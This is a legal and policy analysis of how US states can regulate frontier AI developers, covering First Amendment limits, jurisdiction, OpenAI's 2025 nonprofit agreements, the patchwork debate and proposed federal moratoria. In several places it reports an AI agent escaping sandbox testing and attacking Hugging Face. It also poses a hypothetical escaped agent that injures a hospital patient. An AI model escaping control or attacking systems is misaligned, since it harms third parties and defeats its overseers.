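Requiring a company to let an auditor inspect its systems and read its documents mostly regulates conduct, so the company would have better objections based on privacy or trade secrets than on the First Amendment. Illinois's requirement that developers publish the auditor's report is easier to challenge, because a company might have to put an outsider's criticism of its safety culture on its own website. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be warier of disclosures that undercut a company's message than of those that explain how a product works. Illinois could reduce this problem by publishing the redacted report itself, because the state would then be the one speaking.

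#### Shutdown orders

The emergency power that California's November report proposed would directly raise the question of whether the First Amendment protects model output. A developer would argue that switching off a model used by millions is a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens, which courts almost never allow. The state would cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The closure also stopped book sales, but officials were targeting conduct unrelated to the books.

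*Arcara* fits well with an order against a model that is breaking into power companies, but less well with an order against one that explains how to make a pathogen, since that danger comes from the information the model provides. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also upheld a law that threatened to shut TikTok down in the United States, because the government's concern was China's access to Americans' data. But Congress had spent years on that concern, while a state official might have only a few hours to decide whether to issue an order.

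### Limits on subpoenas

A subpoena can also violate the First Amendment. This matters because states have obtained unpublished information on the Hugging Face attack mainly through their attorneys general. Ordinarily, an investigator can demand records if the inquiry is within the office's authority and the request is relevant and reasonably specific. The Constitution sets a higher standard when a subpoena would expose someone's associations or punish their opinions. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership list.

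In 2023, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centers, for information that included donors' identities, to find out whether it had misled donors and clients. First Choice challenged the subpoena in federal court, but lower courts said it had sued too early because only a state court could force it to comply. In 2026, the Supreme Court sided with First Choice, holding that the demand for donor information was itself enough of an injury for a federal court to hear the case. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

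A developer can use that ruling to seek a federal hearing before it hands anything over, which could delay an investigation by months. The developer still needs a plausible First Amendment injury. Logs of what an AI agent did inside a server contain no information about anyone's political associations. Alabama's request for the name of every OpenAI employee who had raised a safety concern is more sensitive, because employees may stop speaking up if they expect the company to give their names to the state.

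A state investigation can also violate the First Amendment if officials open it in retaliation for speech. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from a media watchdog, because he had probably made it in retaliation for the group's reporting on X. An AI company could make the same argument against an official who investigates it for its chatbot's politics. In July 2025, for example, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after complaining that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump poorly on antisemitism. A retaliation claim against California's subpoena to OpenAI would be much weaker, because the subpoena followed an intrusion into another company.

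## State authority over companies that operate worldwide

Even a state law that satisfies the First Amendment may not reach the conduct it is meant to control. A developer can have its headquarters in San Francisco, its data centers in Texas and customers around the world. To regulate such a company, a state needs courts with jurisdiction over it, a law that can govern conduct outside the state, and a way to enforce the courts' judgments.

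### Jurisdiction over the company

A state's courts can hear almost any claim against a company chartered or headquartered there. Against other companies, they can normally hear only claims connected with what the company deliberately does in the state. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court let Montana's courts hear a suit over a crash there because Ford sold and advertised the same kind of car in the state, even though it had designed, built and first sold the car involved elsewhere.

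Florida's suit over ChatGPT depends on this rule. The OpenAI companies it names are Delaware entities based in San Francisco, but according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida and brings in millions of dollars a year there. The state also claims jurisdiction over Altman, who lives in California, because he allegedly directed the conduct that harmed Floridians.

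States other than California and Delaware would find it harder to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI hadn't released the model to customers in those states. A state's courts can usually hear a claim against a company only if the company directed its own conduct at that state, and it is unclear whether a company does so when its AI agent picks the target without the company's knowledge.

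A state can also require companies to consent to being sued in its courts. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania require any company that registers to do business there to accept lawsuits on any subject. The plaintiff, a Virginian, blamed his cancer on chemicals he had handled at work in Virginia and Ohio. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, treats *Mallory* as one of two recent rulings that loosened the limits on states' reach. New York, which requires frontier developers to register, could make them give similar consent when they do. But Justice Alito, whose vote was necessary for the majority in *Mallory*, suggested that such a requirement might violate the dormant Commerce Clause.

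### Pork Producers and conduct in other states

A state with jurisdiction over a company can't necessarily apply its own law to everything the company does. Under the Constitution's due process and full faith and credit clauses, a state must have a "significant contact" with conduct outside its borders to regulate it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, states also may not discriminate against out-of-state business or excessively burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law.

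The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost, according to Justia. The producers conceded that the law didn't discriminate against them. They argued instead for an "almost per se" ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere, according to the Court's summary on FindLaw. All nine justices rejected that rule, which would have endangered the many ordinary state laws that affect business in other states.

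The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. They lost that claim too, but the justices disagreed about why:

- Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that judges can't weigh economic costs against moral benefits such as the humane treatment of animals.
- Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought that the producers hadn't alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.
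- Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson would have sent the case back to see whether the producers could show an undue burden, as National Review (2023) reported.

Across the separate opinions, six justices thought courts could do this kind of weighing, and five, including Barrett, thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Only four held both views, so the producers lost. A future challenger with better evidence of its costs might win. The Court also left room to challenge a law that directly regulates out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state.

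Critics of state AI laws emphasize the limits on state power that survived *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court's 2023 pork ruling. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the dormant Commerce Clause is "far from dormant". R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* says that AI has much closer ties to interstate commerce than pork does. But the International Center for Law & Economics, which also wants federal rules, concedes that the ruling was part of a "significant retreat" by the courts, and asks Congress and the executive branch to act instead.

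An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that online companies can now tailor their products to each state's rules, so one state's law need not control what people see in another. This is a good argument for rules about a chatbot's features, which a company can switch off in one state, but a weaker one for rules about training, because no developer would train a separate frontier model for New York. However, Proposition 12 also governed farming far from California, and rebuilding barns costs a farmer far more, relative to revenue, than publishing a safety plan costs a large developer.

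New York's and Illinois's frontier laws fall mainly on companies based elsewhere. That alone probably doesn't count as discrimination. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil refiners owning gas stations, even though Maryland had no refiners of its own.

### Enforcing a judgment elsewhere

States must normally enforce each other's final money judgments, but the Supreme Court has long made an exception for penal ones. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), it refused to help Wisconsin collect a fine from a Louisiana insurer. A civil penalty under the RAISE Act might fall under the same exception, because a company would pay it to the state as punishment. New York might then have to collect from the company's bank accounts and customers in New York, which should be easy enough for a $1 million penalty.

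A state court's orders to change how a company works are harder to enforce outside the state. A New York judge can fine a company for contempt but can't send officials into a Texas data center.

### A model trained in Texas and sold in New York

Suppose a company based in California trains a model in a Texas data center and sells access to it in New York. All three states have some authority over the company:

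| | Texas | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims its courts can hear | Those connected with the data center or sales in Texas | Almost any | Those connected with sales in New York |
| Conduct its law can most safely govern | Security and operations at the data center | Decisions that staff make at headquarters | What the company sells in New York, and on what conditions |
| Main weakness | No law like SB 53 | The computing happens in Texas | Little hold on a model nobody uses in New York |
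| What it can act against | Hardware and local revenue | Headquarters, staff and local revenue | Local revenue |

New York can probably require a developer to have a safety framework as a condition of selling its model in the state, much as California sets conditions for selling pork. The RAISE Act's requirement for quarterly summaries of internal use is more open to challenge, because it could cover a model used only by the company's own staff in California and Texas. Such a model resembles pork that never reaches California. New York could reply that an agent that escaped from an internal test could attack a hospital in New York as easily as one in Texas.

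The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would go further by restricting a model's deployment in New York and limiting the computing power used to train it. The deployment restriction would be fairly safe legally, since it concerns business done in New York. The limit on computing power would be much riskier if the training took place in Texas on a Californian company's orders.

California is in the best position to regulate testing, because the staff who design the tests and decide when to stop them work there. State courts usually presume that a law applies only within the state's borders, so a court would still have to find that the legislature meant to cover computing in another state. SB 53 defines the developers it covers by their models and revenue rather than their location, which supports the state's argument but doesn't settle the question.

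### OpenAI's 2025 agreements

California and Delaware's authority over OpenAI comes from its origins as a charity. OpenAI's founders set up a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in the state.

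OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated it. In 2025, under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

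OpenAI didn't concede that California law applied. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) referred to "the purported inapplicability of the internal affairs doctrine". Under that doctrine, the law of the state where a corporation is chartered governs its internal management, which would favor applying Delaware law. Because of the October settlement, no court had to decide the question.

#### Safety commitments

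The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains unusually strong safety terms:

- When the for-profit company's directors decide a safety or security issue, they may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the for-profit board but may attend its meetings.
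- Within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

#### Information and enforcement

OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the nonprofit's powers or a headquarters move out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review these transactions at OpenAI's expense, which eases his staffing problem for corporate changes but not for safety incidents. The agreement does not expressly require OpenAI to report an escaped agent or hand over its logs.

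Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes, and Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that Jennings's office would monitor the company quarterly alongside California's.

The California agreement sets no penalties for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI accepted that court's jurisdiction, so Bonta wouldn't have to argue about where to sue. He would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to keep a particular promise. He could also argue that OpenAI had given him inaccurate information, since he relied on its information when he agreed not to object. A judge would presumably hesitate to undo the whole restructuring after investors had relied on it.

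#### What happened in 2026

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's suit against Altman that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, calls this encouraging but reports no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It is unclear whether the committee knew about the sandbox failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. A few part-time directors would struggle to follow hundreds of agents without help.

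On September 9, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a director who serves only on the nonprofit's. The nine directors other than Christiano and Kolter serve on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI. A director who approves a release for the company is therefore likely to help judge it for the nonprofit.

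Delaware has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The front page of the California Attorney General's November lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, doesn't cite the 2025 agreement. Neither attorney general appears to have publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the 2025 agreements.

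OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public may give states another opportunity to act. The company filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The Economic Security Project announced that a coalition has asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to check OpenAI's compliance before the offering. Investors would want to know about a dispute over who controls the company, so a threat to sue would be more powerful before the offering than after.

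This kind of oversight also depends on who holds office. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, reported that a new political group linked to the AI industry had advertised heavily in the Democratic primary.

#### Could states do the same to other developers?

Other developers have given states no comparable opportunity to intervene. *OpenAI Completed Restructuring, Freeing It to Go Public* notes that Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. But in Delaware that status mainly lets larger shareholders sue if directors neglect the public purpose. The attorney general doesn't represent the public as she does for a charity. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation, though xAI had reportedly dropped that status the year before. Google's parent and Meta are ordinary corporations.

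Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers, but this is a drastic remedy for a weak safety test. A legislature could create leverage like that over OpenAI by making safety commitments a condition of keeping a charter. Companies could then move their charters to Nevada or Texas, which could reduce the incorporation revenue that makes up a large share of Delaware's income.

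### Threats to leave

During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that moving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to companies that did business in the state wherever they were based. He was right about products sold in California, but a move would weaken the state's authority over internal testing, which is the subject of its current lawsuit.

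California could lose a lot if AI companies left. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and says the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta treated OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state as one of the concessions he had won. But the commitment is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, and the agreement gives Bonta notice of a move but no express veto.

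There is little evidence that frontier safety laws have made any company leave a state. xAI had its main office in San Francisco in April 2025, and SpaceX, its current owner, is based in Texas. Musk moved SpaceX's headquarters there in 2024, before SB 53 existed, after criticizing a California law on transgender students. xAI has also fought California's training-data law in court instead of leaving the market.

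Companies sometimes withhold products from a jurisdiction because of its laws. In 2022 Meta switched off some augmented-reality filters in Illinois and Texas because of those states' biometric privacy laws. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the privacy regulator objected, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy controls. Illinois's privacy law lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so violations can cost a company with millions of users far more than SB 53's penalties. No developer appears to have withheld a model from California because of SB 53. A threat to withhold a model would be more credible against a small state with unusual requirements, since the company would lose fewer customers.

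### Foreign developers and open weights

Selling subscriptions to Californians could give a Chinese developer enough contact with the state to be sued there, while merely posting a model on a global website may not. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts couldn't hear an injured worker's suit against an English manufacturer whose machine had reached the state through an American distributor, because the manufacturer hadn't targeted New Jersey.

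States can have trouble collecting money from foreign defendants even after winning in court. In 2025 a federal court ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. China took no part in the case, so Missouri has to look for Chinese assets in the United States that it can legally seize. A foreign AI company with no American offices or bank accounts could ignore a much smaller penalty.

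States have more control over their own purchases than over which foreign products the public can use. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek's software from government devices in early 2025. But a federal judge blocked Montana's statewide ban on TikTok in 2023, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment and intruded on federal power over foreign affairs.

Openly released weights are hard for a state to control even when the developer is American. A state can require a developer to assess a model's risks before publishing it, and California could enforce that requirement against Meta, for example. After publication, anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, where a shutdown order to the developer has no effect.

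A state could order a website's operator to stop offering a dangerous model to its residents, but the operator might raise First Amendment objections, and people could download the model elsewhere. The state can still regulate the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use the model within its borders, and prosecute people who use it to commit crimes there.

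## The growth of state AI bills and the patchwork argument

If every state used its authority over frontier developers, the same five to ten companies could face fifty sets of rules. Critics call this a patchwork and often cite the number of AI bills as evidence. That number has grown very quickly, but only about one in a hundred of the bills concerns frontier models.

### How many bills there are

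The most widely used count of state AI legislation comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves all fifty legislatures. Its *Legislatures Focused on AI in 2024* (2024) says NCSL was tracking more than 400 AI measures that year, while the software trade group BSA (2024) counted almost 700. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a firm that follows state bills for clients, shows the growth most clearly: fewer than 200 bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Lawmakers introduced more than 1,500 in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents startups.

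| Year | AI bills introduced (broad counts) | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | Laws or resolutions in 18 states |
| 2024 | 400 to 700 | Nearly 100 |
| 2025 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 100 to 159 |
| 2026 | Over 1,500 | 109 by July 1 |

The counts differ partly because trackers make them at different times of year. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, counts 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025, but it uses NCSL data from July 10 and so misses SB 53, which Newsom signed in September. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 121 laws by July 1, 2025, and 159 by the end of the year.

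Trackers also define "AI bill" differently. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted only 210 bills in 2025 because it left out subjects such as elections and criminal law, where bills rarely put duties on AI companies. Totals also depend on whether a tracker counts identical bills separately. New York's RAISE Act, for example, had one bill number in each house, so it could count as one bill or two.

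Gluck and colleagues classified 2.9 percent of their 210 bills (about six) as frontier and foundation model bills and another 5.4 percent (about eleven) as AI safety bills. Even if all seventeen concerned frontier developers, they would make up only 1.5 percent of CCIA's 1,134 bills. Only two of the 159 laws that Brennen counted for 2025, California's and New York's, were comprehensive frontier laws. Illinois added a third in 2026, and Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers without adopting the other requirements.

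Most of the other bills have little to do with catastrophic risk. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that government use of AI was the most common subject, with 223 bills. Bills on AI in health rose from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills as evidence that fifty states were going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) answers that only 26 of the bills enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies.

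States passed AI laws slightly more slowly in the first half of 2026, and the number of states that had passed any fell from 39 to 29. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some of them. The legislative calendar also explains part of the decline, because Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Those four states passed 35 of the 131 laws in CCIA's table for 2025.

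### How texts spread

Legislators often start from someone else's bill. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, writes model AI legislation, and the National Conference of State Legislatures has a working group on AI, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. Connecticut Senator James Maroney led another group, which grew to include more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. Colorado's 2024 AI Act closely followed a bill that Maroney wrote for Connecticut but could not get passed there.

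Frontier bills share even more of their text. Their threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. SB 53 lowered the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50, and CSIS found the figure of 50 in New York's and Illinois's laws and in a Massachusetts bill. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act an example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California.

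Another reason for the similarity, according to CSIS, is that the same few companies, researchers and advocacy groups helped draft most of these rules. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of California's expert report, was also vice chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI models.

OpenAI has changed its approach to state laws. In March 2025 it proposed exempting companies from state rules on frontier model security if they let the federal government review their models. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive should be avoiding "the state stuff". By May 2026, with Congress deadlocked, he was lobbying states to pass similar laws that the industry could accept. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that he calls this "reverse federalism" and wants a "critical mass" of states to join.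 In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

This strategy fits CSIS's finding that modest bills that mirror industry practice pass while stronger ones fail. None of the later state bills that CSIS compared includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Lawmakers added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's negotiators also dropped mandatory outside evaluation.

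However, CSIS compared only six state bills, and two of the laws do not fully fit its rule. SB 53 passed even though OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. The Illinois bill kept its audit requirement, and OpenAI endorsed it. A company's support can therefore help a stronger bill pass, so it is hard to tell whether a modest bill passed because it was modest or because the industry had stopped opposing it.

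### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the country's first broad law on AI discrimination in May 2024, four weeks after a senator introduced it. The law required companies that used high-risk systems to tell people about them, assess their effects, and guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but told lawmakers he was worried about how it would affect the technology industry, and asked them to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

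Lawmakers failed to agree on changes to the act in the 2025 session. In August, in a special session called partly to deal with the act, they postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026. A working group convened by the governor then proposed a replacement, according to *State Spotlight*, published by DU CAID, a University of Denver project. In May 2026, about a month after xAI sued over the original act, lawmakers replaced it with a much narrower one.

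This is fair evidence of hurried lawmaking. The legislature approved broad duties before settling whom they should cover or what they would cost, then needed two years to correct itself while companies had to prepare for a law that never took effect. But the long delay before the start date served its purpose by sparing companies from having to comply with the original version. The replacement also does not prove that the first draft was bad, since businesses had lobbied against it throughout and the state was defending it in court.

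Other states learned from Colorado's AI law before Colorado changed course. None enacted a comparable stand-alone law in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar act that year. Gluck and colleagues found legislators moving to narrower bills that mostly required disclosure. The best-known frontier laws also needed second attempts, with California replacing a vetoed bill and New York rewriting an act its governor had already signed.

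### Legislatures' time and expertise

Many state legislators have little time to study AI. The Texas legislature meets for 140 days every two years, and North Dakota's for at most 80. Full-time legislatures average about 1,250 staff, while the most part-time ones average about 160. On a small staff, one lawyer may draft bills on AI, water rights and school funding in the same week.

To make up for limited expertise, 31 states have set up AI committees, and 18 of those have published reports. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the reports with academic research on AI risks and found that the committees discussed benefits more than risks and their accounts of risks were often cursory.

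The argument about part-time lawmakers is weakest for frontier AI because California, New York and Illinois all have full-time legislatures, as do Massachusetts and Michigan, the other two states in CSIS's comparison. Legislatures with full-time staff still make mistakes, such as the apparently wrong section numbers in New York's and Illinois's confidentiality exemptions. A legislature can fix such an error in a single sentence. Deciding how much risk a developer may take is harder, and Congress would face the same problem.

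### The cost of complying with different laws

Critics make two versions of the patchwork argument. The more common one is that a company with customers in many states has to pay lawyers and engineers to follow many different rules. Engine warns that a startup with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations. Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a figure that 65 percent of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting AI laws. The figure doesn't measure actual costs, but the worry is reasonable for laws on hiring tools or chatbots, which can apply to small companies.

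The frontier laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they impose almost nothing on startups. Suppose that each state's frontier law required a developer to hire ten more people at $300,000 a year each:

| States with a frontier law | Cost per developer | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $40 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9 million | 1.8% | 0.02% |
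| 50 | $150 million | 30% | 0.4% |

A company the size of OpenAI could afford to comply with even fifty such laws, but one just above the threshold could not. Ten people per state is a high estimate, though, because the laws share so much text. A developer can use the same safety framework in all three states, so its second and third filings should cost much less than its first.

Much of what critics call the cost of a patchwork is the cost of strict rules. Crenshaw says that one California privacy rule on algorithms will cost businesses more than half a billion dollars, but a federal rule with the same requirements would cost at least as much. Only the extra cost of differences between states supports the patchwork argument.

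Companies have also dealt with differing state laws before. According to BSA, all fifty states passed laws between 2002 and 2018 requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches. Those laws have different deadlines and definitions, so a company that loses customer data may have to check dozens of them. This is tedious and costs legal fees, but it hasn't stopped companies from selling software nationwide.

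### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. About $39 billion of that would come from cheaper contracts. To calculate this portion, CCIA starts with $1.3 trillion in federal spending on professional services over ten years. It says AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive, and assumes that uniform rules would increase AI adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3 percent saving. CCIA offers no evidence that state laws reduce adoption by anything like 20 percent.

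The other $561 billion is additional tax revenue. CCIA takes a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, adds up the extra output for each year, and multiplies the total by 17.3 percent, the usual federal share of GDP:

$3.244 trillion × 17.3% = $561 billion

The Penn Wharton figure, however, is a forecast of everything AI will add to the economy. CCIA's calculation credits all of it to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP if states kept their laws. CCIA itself claims only that adoption would slow significantly and most of the benefits would arrive later. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the growth, the extra revenue would be $56 billion, and if a hundredth, less than $6 billion.

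Six months earlier, the same economist had put the savings at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). He reached the $600 billion figure mainly by using a different growth forecast and letting the gains build up over time, not by finding new evidence about state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on CCIA's assumptions rather than an independent estimate. Neither calculation subtracts any harm the state laws might prevent.

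The estimate is therefore almost no help in judging the cost of frontier laws. CCIA assumes that each state will pass two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with another state's, but it doesn't name two existing laws that a company couldn't obey at the same time.

### One incident under three states' rules

The other version of the patchwork argument concerns oversight. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* warns of 50 safety standards, reporting requirements and reporting agencies. Even if the companies could afford to comply, the states might not be able to staff the agencies. Four engineers in each state would make 200 in total, or at least 20 for each large developer, but each office would still have only four.

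The states' reporting rules overlap. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2028, a large developer discovers that one of its agents has escaped from an internal test, broken into a hospital's network and shut down equipment, injuring a patient. The company has already stopped the agent. In both California and New York, loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes bodily injury. Illinois's act is similar, so the incident would probably count there too.

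| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the financial regulator | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or could reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 15 days |
| Report due | March 16 | 9 a.m. on March 4 | March 16 |
| If people were still in imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours | 24 hours |

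These deadlines differ but don't conflict. The company could write one account and send it to all four offices by the morning of March 4. The duplication would come afterwards, when several offices might ask separate questions while the company's engineers were still investigating. SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES accept another state's report in place of the one SB 53 requires.

If the hospital were in Ohio, the three states with frontier laws would receive reports, but Ohio, where the patient was hurt, has no frontier law entitling it to one.

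A less clear-cut incident would be harder to handle. Cal OES decided that the attack on Hugging Face wasn't reportable, but New York's office could read the same definition differently. The company could satisfy both states by reporting to both, but its lawyers might hesitate because California's attorney general could use its New York report as evidence that it considered the incident serious.

A single federal agency could remove much of this duplication, but developers that sell models in Europe would still have to report there. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

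### How long the laws will stay alike

The best reply to the patchwork argument is that the frontier laws have converged. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that other states will adopt the existing frameworks instead of inventing new ones, which would give developers something close to a national standard. Writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane similarly describes the three states' laws as a step toward a common baseline.

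Some critics object to this outcome too, because it lets California set policy for the whole country. The objection is reasonable on democratic grounds, since voters in Ohio don't elect California's legislators. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that fifty states will adopt fifty different sets of rules.

The laws may also diverge again. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would be shorter than New York's, and the spending test in the RAISE Act 2.0 would cover companies that California's law leaves out. Michigan's bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million to train, if the developer had spent $100 million on models over the previous year. Each change could be sensible by itself and still force companies to recheck which rules apply to them. States could avoid some of this by agreeing on common definitions and one reporting form, while still letting each legislature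 decide how strict the remaining duties should be.

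## The fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws

States could agree to make their frontier AI laws more alike, but most critics of the patchwork would rather have Congress remove it. Members of Congress have made several proposals to do this since May 2025. The early proposals would have blocked nearly all state AI laws without creating any federal supervision, while later ones would block fewer laws and provide a federal supervisor.

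| Proposal | State laws it would block | For how long | Federal supervision it would create |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI | 10 years | None |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | The same with more exceptions, in states that took new broadband money | 5 years | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on how developers build AI models | 3 years | Safety plans, audits and incident reports |
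| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date in the sponsor's summary | The same, plus a new office and emergency orders |
| Rewritten FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only weaker laws on those subjects | Unclear | The same, plus rules on automated AI research |

### The ten-year ban of 2025

House Republicans put the first moratorium into the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including laws already in force. It exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to use, and general laws that treated AI like other technology doing the same job. An attorney general could still have sued over false advertising, but California couldn't have enforced SB 53 until 2035. The House passed the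 bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it.

A budget bill of this kind can pass the Senate by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. But Senate rules require each provision to be mainly about federal spending or revenue, which a ban on state laws isn't. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on grants. The bill would add $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with about $42 billion to bring internet service to places without it. A state that took any of the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

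This made the moratorium formally voluntary. The new money averaged $10 million a state, which California or New York could easily have turned down. Opponents argued that the wording also put states' shares of the original $42 billion at risk, and few states could have given those up.

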